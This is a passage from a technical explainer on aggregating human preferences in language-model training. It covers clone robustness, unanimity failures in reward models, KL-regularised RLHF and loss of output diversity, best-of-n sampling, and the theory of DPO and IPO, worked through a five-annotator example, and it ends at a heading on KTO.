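Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses tend to cluster around a few typical answers, producing near-duplicates that vary in phrasing, order and length. Developers can find and merge exact copies fairly easily, but paraphrases are harder. The number of versions of an answer in the data may therefore reflect the model's tendencies more than people's preferences.

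Voting theorists call immunity to this problem *independence of clones*. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang adapted the idea to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They call a training method robust if adding a response similar enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes any other score. They proved that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust in this sense.

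The researchers also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotators, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Descriptions centred on romance got the highest average score in the original dataset, but those centred on art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. They built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they don't claim to know how common it is in real data.

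The proposed fix gives each response a weight based on how unusual it is. If every possible response is a point in a space where similar responses lie close together, a response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. In the paper's example, three points on a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third point is added, the two share a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two points' weights fall only slightly. Each comparison counts in proportion to the weights of both its responses, so a cluster of paraphrases has about as much influence as a single response would. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave roughly the same average scores with and without the near-duplicates.

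The guarantee assumes that there are enough comparisons for every pair, that each annotator's opinion changes only gradually as responses become less similar, and that the developer has chosen a sensible measure of similarity. Choosing that measure requires a judgement about what matters in a response. C is A with padding, so a measure based on content might treat the two as close. If A and C each get a quarter of the weight and B gets half, A's weighted average is 57.5% and B's is 55%, so A stays narrowly ahead. If A and C each get less than a fifth, B wins. Halpern and colleagues say that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but does have to specify when two responses count as close.

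### When the score reverses a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers A to C, a reward model with free scores always ranks A higher. This property is called *unanimity*, or Pareto optimality, and every standard voting rule has it. It holds here because anyone who prefers C to some third response also prefers A to that response, so A's Borda count must be higher.

Real reward models compute all their scores from the same set of weights, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this can be enough to make a trained model score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Their proof covers *linear* reward models, which keep the embedding fixed and train only the final weights, and it holds for the logistic loss and a wide range of similar losses.

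Their counterexample uses two unnamed features, which might be called detail and clarity. Three of the responses are as follows:

| Response | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two thirds of the annotators value detail and clarity equally, so they rank X first, Y second and Z third. The other third dislike detail and don't care about clarity, so they rank them in the opposite order. The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and clarity a weight of zero. With these votes, the best-fitting score for Y is exactly halfway between the scores for X and Z. X, Y and Z are evenly spaced in detail, so giving clarity any weight would not improve the fit.

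Now add a near-copy of Z with slightly less detail (0.99) and slightly more clarity (1.02). The first group prefers the copy because its total is higher, and the second group prefers it because it has less detail. But the reward model values detail and ignores clarity, so it gives the copy a lower score than Z. The comparison between Z and its copy is in the training data, but the two responses are so similar that getting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. (The full counterexample also includes near-copies of X and Y, which keep the weights close to where they were.)

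Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure as a budget of weight. When annotators disagree, large weights raise the training loss because they make the model confidently wrong about some annotators' choices. The limited weight goes to the differences that are largest or appear most often in the data. A small, rare difference can get too little weight even if everyone agrees about it.

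Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from neural networks with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers, the type of network behind current language models. But their counterexamples use more responses as the reward model becomes more flexible, and the proofs give little information about how often unanimity fails.

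Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, as Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response could then be better than another by every principle and still get a lower score.

They also found that changing the data can restore unanimity for linear models. This works if the comparisons evenly cover every direction of difference between responses, all the differences are the same size, and at least two voters disagree about something. If the sizes vary, unanimity can fail even with perfectly even coverage, but developers can equalise the sizes by rescaling. Even coverage is harder to achieve and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

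### Training for a different voting rule

Ge and colleagues tried to replace the aggregation rule itself. They first tested a loss that penalises the model only for disagreeing with majorities. This loss satisfies *pairwise majority consistency*, which means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the model can produce it, the model will learn that ranking. But the loss still fails unanimity, as does every other rule for linear models that depends only on which side won each majority vote.

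They then designed a rule that satisfies both conditions, called *leximax Copeland subject to PO*. It considers only rankings that the linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the responses that come first in at least one of these rankings, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place in the same way. For the five annotators it gives B, A, C. The rule requires the majority's choice and any unanimous preference for every pair, which developers would have to estimate from samples. It also assumes that a linear model can represent each annotator's ranking. And because it solves a long series of small optimisation problems instead of minimising a loss, it doesn't fit easily into the usual way of training neural networks.

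An and colleagues wrote smooth loss functions modelled on two voting rules, the Copeland rule and the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. In both loss functions, the benefit of widening the gap between two scores levels off, so a narrow win counts almost as much as a large one.

The guarantees An and colleagues prove are weaker than the names of their methods suggest. For the Copeland version, they prove that the loss favours the majority's choice when there is only one pair. The ordinary logistic loss does that too, yet it still put A ahead of B. The Copeland version also needs a penalty on large gaps, and the size of the penalty can decide the winner. With a very small penalty, the five annotators' votes produce B, A, C. With a large one, the gaps stay too small for the loss to level off, and the result is the Borda order again. An and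 colleagues also limit their claims to rankings that the reward model can represent. Their summary table lists the Kemeny rule for linear models as satisfying unanimity, but Ge and colleagues had shown that restricting the rule to linear models breaks unanimity.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a more practical algorithm for linear models. On both synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm violated unanimity and majority consistency less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model. It can also handle annotators who judged only some of the pairs and majority preferences that form cycles. The paper leaves open how to extend the method to non-linear reward models and how to run it efficiently on large numbers of responses, both of which developers of current language models would need.

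Majority consistency may not be the right goal. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that if two groups want different things, a majority-consistent rule follows the first group completely when it makes up 51% of annotators and the second group completely when the first shrinks to 49%. They suggest that in many applications people might prefer something in between.

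## Optimising against the score: reinforcement learning and rejection sampling

A reward model only scores answers. In the five-annotator example, it gives 1.55 to the careful answer A, 1.24 to the blunt answer B and 0 to the padded answer C. The developer has to use those scores to change how the language model (the policy) answers, either by reinforcement learning or by rejection sampling. Both methods can make the policy give A almost every time, even though A scores only slightly higher than B.

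### One round of reinforcement learning

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward score of the policy's responses, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Developers average the whole expression over many prompts. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the top-scoring response every time, however small its lead. The penalty also helps preserve the reference policy's abilities and limits the damage when the reward model overrates strange responses. Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a larger β in their formulas means a weaker penalty.

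Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The current policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each response. The program then subtracts β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so a response loses points if the policy already gives it much more probability than the reference policy did.
3. The program compares each result with a baseline, such as the average for that prompt.
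4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of above-baseline responses more probable and those of below-baseline responses less probable. A bigger margin produces a bigger adjustment.

The next round uses new responses from the updated policy. No annotator takes part in this process, so developers can train on far more responses than people have judged.

In the five-annotator example, the policy starts by giving each response a probability of one third, and the average score is 0.93. A and B both score above that average, so the first updates make them more likely and C less likely. Once C is rare, the average is above B's score but still below A's, so further training starts to make B less likely too.

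### The policy that training aims for

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put the reward inside the logarithm of the penalty term. The objective becomes

−β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ] = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β · log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a version of this argument to show that maximising the penalised reward amounts to moving the policy towards π*. Real training only approximates π*, because it works from samples, changes weights that all responses share and usually stops early.

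For any two responses, the formula gives the odds

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β ).

The reference policy's odds are multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap between the scores. Starting from equal probabilities, the five annotators' scores lead to these policies:

| β | A (careful) | B (blunt) | C (padded) | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
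| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 23% | 0.2% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | about 95% | about 5% | almost 0 | 0.91 |

At β = 1, the odds of A against B match the reward model's prediction that A beats B 58% of the time. At β = 0.1, the same gap of 0.31 counts ten times as much, and A becomes about 21 times as likely as B. Three of the five annotators prefer B, the blunt answer, yet the model gives it only about one time in twenty. Aggregation put A slightly ahead, and optimisation greatly widened that lead. Here the effect has almost eliminated the majority's first choice, although researchers usually describe it as a threat to minorities.

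A value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Reinforcement learning turns gaps between scores into odds even when the reward model learned from majority labels, which leave the size of those gaps arbitrary.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, every response the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter in practice. At β = 0.1, C keeps a probability of about two in ten million, so a user would never see it. Losing C does no harm, but a response that some people want could become just as rare.

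### The influence of the reference policy

A response with a higher score can still have a lower probability. Halpern and colleagues show that the optimum preserves the Borda order only in how much each response's probability grows relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy had given A 30%, B 60% and C 10%. At β = 1, B would still lead A by 58% to 39%, but at β = 0.1, A would have about 91%.

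In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that this influence is a bias that would remain even if the reward model were perfect. For example, if the reward model correctly predicts a 60–40 preference for response B over response A, but the reference policy favours A by 90 to 10, training at β = 1 produces a policy that gives B only 14% of the time. They coined the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. They also pointed out that with no penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the model follow the 51% every time.

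To check whether reference policies are that lopsided, they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's predictions were more even. They suspected that length was responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If they are right, this limits what the test can show about opinions, because a model can give a blunt recommendation in thousands of different wordings, and each one can be very improbable even if the model is often blunt.

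The reference policy also sets the relative probabilities of responses that score equally well. If it makes one response nine times as likely as another with the same score, the optimal policy does too, at every value of β. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm a developer uses to optimise it. In their conference abstract, they list a weak penalty and equal rewards as common settings in which this happens.

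### How much diversity models lose

Measurements on real models confirm that post-training makes responses less varied, but reinforcement learning is not always the main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, whose makers published a copy from each stage of training. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

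| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity when it learned to imitate reasoning written by just two teacher models. The version trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of its diversity, even without a KL penalty. But its rewards came mostly from automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and code, so this is not a test of RLHF with a reward model. Reinforcement learning also reduced diversity substantially where it rewarded a task directly. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning alone.

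More direct evidence about RLHF comes from summarisation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which RLHF with PPO reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts.

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that among correct answers alone, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained on one programming benchmark, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 attempts at a story amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9. The loss is harder to justify on contested questions. On prompts from the PRISM dataset, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly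 often, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

#### Losing the ability to take another view

A model with one default answer could still serve people who disagree with it if it changed its answer when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training weakens this ability too. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models towards one side and, at intervals, measured both the default answer and how well the model followed an instruction to take either side.

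As training continued, the favoured side came to dominate the models' default answers, including on topics left out of the training. The models also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side on request. Both effects appeared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made the models even worse at arguing for or choosing the other side after the same number of training steps.

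The models mostly failed to recognise which answer matched the requested view, and only a small share of the failures looked like refusals. When the researchers gave a Llama model a little extra training on recognising both sides, its ability to follow either instruction rose from near zero to over 90%, and its default answers mostly stayed the same. Some of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task, because the recognition questions resembled the instructions in the test. The original training data was also deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what strong pressure in one direction can do. Commercial models learn from many objectives at once and may lose less.

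#### A disputed measurement

Claims that all language models now write alike may be overstated. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind". In its main example, 25 models asked for a metaphor about time gave answers that fell into just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses but weavers in only 13.6%, and there were many rarer images. Time also drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried.

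They also questioned the original test of similarity, which used responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas passed the original threshold for being alike. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this similarity is unusual. The dispute also concerns finished models, and neither side's figures isolate the effect of preference training.

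### Ways to keep more than one answer

A developer can raise β or stop training early, but either also gives up some of the intended improvement. Researchers have proposed several more selective remedies, which do not all have the same goal.

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to reproduce the preference proportions in the reward model. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely, which removes the reference policy's influence. The first version made OPT-1.3B write nonsense, because most strings of tokens are nonsense and the bonus spread probability over them too. A second version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. It reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, on a measure designed for this purpose.

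For the five annotators, this method's target is the β = 1 result: 51% for A, 38% for B and 11% for C. This is odd because it includes C, the padded answer, even though all five people prefer A to it. The target also favours A over B, because it matches the reward model's proportions rather than the annotators' votes.

Other remedies try to preserve several good solutions to the same problem. GX-Chen et al. rescale the rewards so that every kind of high-scoring response gets a substantial probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising average reward. Training reinforces a response more often if the policy produces it more often, so the paper proposes dividing each reward by the response's probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates the *forward* KL divergence, which penalises a policy for giving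 low probability to any response that is likely under the target distribution. The usual *reverse* version mainly penalises a policy for producing responses that are unlikely under that distribution.

Changing the direction of the divergence cannot help if the target is lopsided. A policy that matches a target of 95% A and 5% B produces B 5% of the time, whichever direction the developer used. GX-Chen et al. likewise report that naive use of either direction fails.

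Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set the share of each *perspective* separately from the reward. They show that the best policy under this constraint changes how often each perspective appears but keeps RLHF's proportions within each one. Suppose the developer wants 40% careful answers and 60% blunt ones, matching the annotators' first choices. At β = 1, the result is 33% A, 60% B and 7% C. At β = 0.1, it is 40% A, 60% B and almost no C. Strong optimisation then removes the padding that everyone dislikes without removing the blunt answer. The practical version requires someone to choose the shares and relies on an AI judge to identify each response's perspective, and the researchers have tried it in only two settings.

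Some remedies work on a finished model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that additional fine-tuning can bring a model's diversity closer to that of its target data, whether the model started with too little or too much. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of responses. But users have to know to ask for alternatives, and experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that heavy one-sided training can make asking less effective.

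### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

Rejection sampling uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. The model generates n responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The developer keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on these responses as if they were demonstrations. Lambert reports that successful projects have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

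Some developers instead keep the highest-scoring responses across *all* prompts. In Lambert's illustration, with five prompts and four responses to each, this selects two responses to one prompt and none to another. This can be a mistake with a Bradley–Terry reward model, because annotators compared responses to the same prompt. Their choices provide no evidence about whether a response that scores 0.7 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 0.6 on another.

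*Best-of-n* uses the same sampling and scoring, but does so when someone asks a question. The system generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Each answer therefore takes n times as much computation to generate, whereas rejection sampling generates the extra responses only once, during training. If the fine-tuned model copied the selected responses perfectly, both methods would produce the same mix of answers.

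Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a formula for that mix, assuming a finite number of possible responses and no tied scores. The probability of ending up with response y is

P(a draw scores no higher than y)ⁿ − P(a draw scores lower than y)ⁿ.

The first part is the chance that none of the n draws beats y, and the second removes the cases where y never came up. In the five-annotator example with n = 4, the chance that all four draws are B or C is (2/3)⁴, or 16/81, and the chance that all four are C is 1/81. A therefore gets 65/81, or 80%, B gets 15/81, or 19%, and C gets 1/81, or 1%. With n = 12, A gets more than 99%.

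Repeating the process has a similar effect. If the model copies the winners perfectly, two rounds with n = 4 are equivalent to one round with n = 16, and A ends up above 99.8%. Unless the developer adds a penalty, nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point.

#### Two common formulas and their limits

Researchers often want to know how far best-of-n moves a model from the reference policy. Many papers gave the KL divergence as exactly

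log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when n² times the probability of the most likely response is much less than 1, which makes the same response unlikely to come up twice. Otherwise it can be far off. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

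They also proved that best-of-n beats a single response from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting ties as half a win. Best-of-n gets n of the n + 1 independent draws, so without ties it has the highest-scoring one n times out of n + 1. Ties lower the rate, but they are rare when n times the probability of the most likely response is small.

The five-annotator example does not satisfy either condition, because it has only three responses. For n = 4, the formulas give a divergence of at most 0.64 and a win rate of at most 80%, and the actual values are 0.56 and 76%. A "win" here means a higher score from the same reward model that picked the response, so the win rate does not directly measure whether people would prefer that response.

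### Choosing between the two methods

Reinforcement learning with β = 0.25 and best-of-n with n = 4 move the example policy almost equally far from the reference. Reinforcement learning gives A 77%, B 23% and C 0.2%, while best-of-n gives A 80%, B 19% and C 1%. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern in their own three-response example, where the two methods could produce quite different policies but had nearly identical win rates for a given KL divergence.

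The policies differ because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A would get 80% whether its score was 0.3 or 3 points above B's. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of the lead, so with a large β it can still produce B often when the scores are close. If the size of the lead has no basis in the votes, as with majority labels, ignoring it may be an advantage.

| | Reinforcement learning | Rejection sampling |
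|---|---|---|
| Cost | New responses and scores throughout training, and complex infrastructure | One batch of responses and scores per round, then ordinary fine-tuning |
| Stability | Harder to run; a KL penalty can limit drift at every step | Easier to run; drift depends on n and on the number of rounds |
| Information used | Order of the scores and size of the gaps | Order only |
| Responses with low scores | Training actively lowers their probability | They drop out of the training data |
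| People who prefer a lower-scoring response | Their choice survives if the gap is small relative to β | Their choice fades as n grows, even if the gap is tiny |

Neither method knows who preferred B, or that it was a majority.

Despite its cost, reinforcement learning has become more important in recent systems. Lambert says the reasons are not well understood, but that reinforcement learning tends to fix a model's minor flaws without damaging its other abilities. For example, one stage of Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used only mathematics prompts, and the model stayed capable across a broad range of tasks.

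Developers now often use rejection sampling to prepare data between other training stages. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then used rejection sampling to build a set of about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned on these. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models trained on preferences. For several systems from 2026, developers first trained separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one model. Kimi K3 was distilled from nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten.

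Sampling and scoring can also supply the preference pairs for DPO, as they did for Apertus 1.5.

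## Direct preference optimisation: training on comparisons without a reward model

RLHF turns comparisons into scores and then uses the scores to change the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), combines the two steps by training the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In ideal conditions, DPO produces the same policies as RLHF from the five annotators' comparisons, including the one at β = 0.1, which gives the careful answer A a probability of about 95%.

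### From the RLHF optimum to a loss

For given scores, the optimal RLHF policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

RLHF starts with the scores and looks for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards, from the policy to the scores. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log[ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ] + β · log Z.

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some set of scores, and the formula gives those scores. The first term is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that the policy produces more often than the reference policy does, and negative for those it produces less often. At β = 0.1, doubling a response's probability gives it an implicit reward of about 0.07.

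The second term looks like an obstacle, because Z is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

r(y) − r(y′) = β · log[ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ] − β · log[ π*(y′)/π_ref(y′) ].

Putting this difference into the logistic loss for reward models gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

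loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred) ] − β · log[ π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] ).

Everything in this formula is easy to compute. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution does not rule out any preferences. For any set of scores, there is an implicit reward that differs only by a constant for each prompt. This constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

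### What one training step does

For each comparison, the program computes the probability of both responses under the current policy and the reference policy. It then adjusts the current policy to raise the log probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. β scales the size of each adjustment. Comparisons that the model already predicts well get little weight, as they do when training a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

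When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so all the implicit rewards are zero. The five annotators' comparisons therefore push A, B and C in the same proportions as in the first step of training a reward model, but here they change the policy.

The loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so training can make the preferred response *less* likely. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of 1%, and training takes the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%. The loss falls because the preferred response's probability has halved while the rejected one's has dropped by a factor of 20. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be ones nobody compared. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, cite several studies of this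 effect.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. In one test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The models were small and the AI judge was an early one, but DPO became popular because it is simple. Researchers have since proposed many variants, but the original loss is still used in systems such as Apertus 1.5 and as the base method in research such as *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026).

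### When DPO and RLHF agree

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the best Bradley–Terry fit has finite scores, even if the Bradley–Terry model does not describe people's preferences correctly. The proof assumes that the policy can give the responses any probabilities and that RLHF uses the best-fitting scores.

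The five-annotator example meets the finite-score condition, even though A beats C by five votes to none. B sometimes beats A, and C sometimes beats B, so the gaps between the responses' scores stay finite. Where these conditions fail, the two methods can produce quite different models.

#### Unanimous pairs

Suppose a prompt has only two responses in the data and every label favours the first. The loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows, so it is lowest when the policy gives the second response zero probability. A larger β slows the approach to this result but does not change it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more one-sided.

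Labels can be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three randomly chosen annotators will all pick it about half the time. Every pair looks unanimous when it has only one label, as most of InstructGPT's comparisons did.

In RLHF, developers regularise the reward model during training, which keeps the gap between its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so β alone constrains the policy less than it appears to. Developers can also stop DPO early, and the policy's shared weights limit how far it moves on any one pair.

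Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three responses and one comparison for each pair. The comparisons formed a consistent ranking, and DPO converged on the top response for every β they tried. In real data, they expect responses that never win a comparison to be more common than responses that always win, because most responses appear only once or twice. DPO drives the probability of the responses that never win towards zero.

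#### How IPO limits the push

Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry score with a response's average win rate, w(y), against responses drawn from the data. The best policy becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β) / Z.

A win rate can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference has limited force. The loss for one comparison is

( log[ π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred) ] − log[ π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] − 1/(2β) )².

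Training now aims for a gap of a fixed size instead of an ever larger one. For two responses that start out equally likely, with every label favouring the first, the best policies are as follows:

| β | First response under DPO | First response under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

With these five annotators, IPO favours the same response as DPO, because the average win rate is the Borda count. At β = 0.1, IPO's best policy gives A 65%, B 33% and C 2%, so the blunt answer is far more likely than under DPO. The comparison is slightly unfair because win rates have a smaller range than Bradley–Terry scores, so the same β restrains IPO more. At β = 0.02, A would be back at about 97%.

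*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's fixed target sets the same gap whether the preferred response is slightly or vastly better, so it overstates slight preferences and understates strong ones, though if a pair has several conflicting labels, their targets average to a smaller gap. The target may also be too small to overcome the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, IPO can reach zero loss while the trained model still gives that response a higher probability. At β = 0.1, this happens when the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than about 148 to 1.

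#### Fixed responses

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs instead of fresh responses, and its loss doesn't depend on the probabilities of responses outside that set. If annotators had compared only responses A and B, the loss would depend on the ratio of their probabilities, and a third response, C, could have any probability without changing the loss. C's probability would depend on how training happened to change the model's weights. A reward model would at least give C a score, though perhaps an inaccurate one.

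*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between fixed and fresh data as one of the main differences among DPO variants. Apertus 1.5 falls between the two because its fixed pairs came from the model itself, so they started out close to what it would generate.

#### Restricted models

The derivation of DPO assumes that training can change the probability of each response independently. A real model uses the same weights for all responses, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO then produces the closest fit the model can reach, and that which fit counts as closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

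Their example has three responses with true scores of 3, 2 and 1 and a policy with a single adjustable number. Changing that number to make the middle response more likely makes the best one less likely, and vice versa. Most of the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst. To fit them, DPO makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and the average reward drops below where it started. This happens even with unlimited data and no mislabelling. RLHF's best policy can't fall below the reference policy's average reward, because keeping the reference policy is always an option. In an earlier example from *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), DPO left a restricted policy unchanged.

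A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so the example proves only that such a failure is possible. Gopalan and colleagues also derived the failure for policies that stay close to the reference. Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss to make up for what the policy can't represent. It consistently beat DPO in their tests on language models.

#### A disputed condition on the reference policy

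In May 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argued that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives only if every pair in the data satisfies

log[ π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(rejected) ] > −( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )/β.

This means RLHF's best policy must make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. When the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly, RLHF's best policy still favours it, as a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference policy. DPO instead keeps raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs in a common dataset failed the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1.

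The theorem is too strong as stated, because whether the methods agree depends on the labels. In the earlier example, 60% of labels prefer B and the reference policy favours A by 90 to 10. The condition fails there at β = 1, yet DPO's loss is lowest when B gets 14%, the same share as under RLHF. If every label favoured B, DPO would push B towards 100%, but it would do that even if the condition held. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO works whether or not the condition holds, and that the methods diverge because the loss always pushes towards the preferred response. Their result is therefore closely related to the problem with unanimous pairs.

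The 45.5% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the reference policy's log ratios had a standard deviation of about 47 across pairs, while the average shift from the reward was only 0.2. Some of this variation probably reflects answer length, so a pair can fail the condition even if the model has no tendency towards worse answers.

Yang and colleagues' practical warning about poor reference policies is more convincing. They deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, then trained it with DPO on the remaining, correctly labelled data. The resulting models won 15% to 17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, after an adjustment for length. Their method, which requires the preferred response to win by an extra margin, reached 24% to 28% from the same starting points.

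### KTO and single approvals

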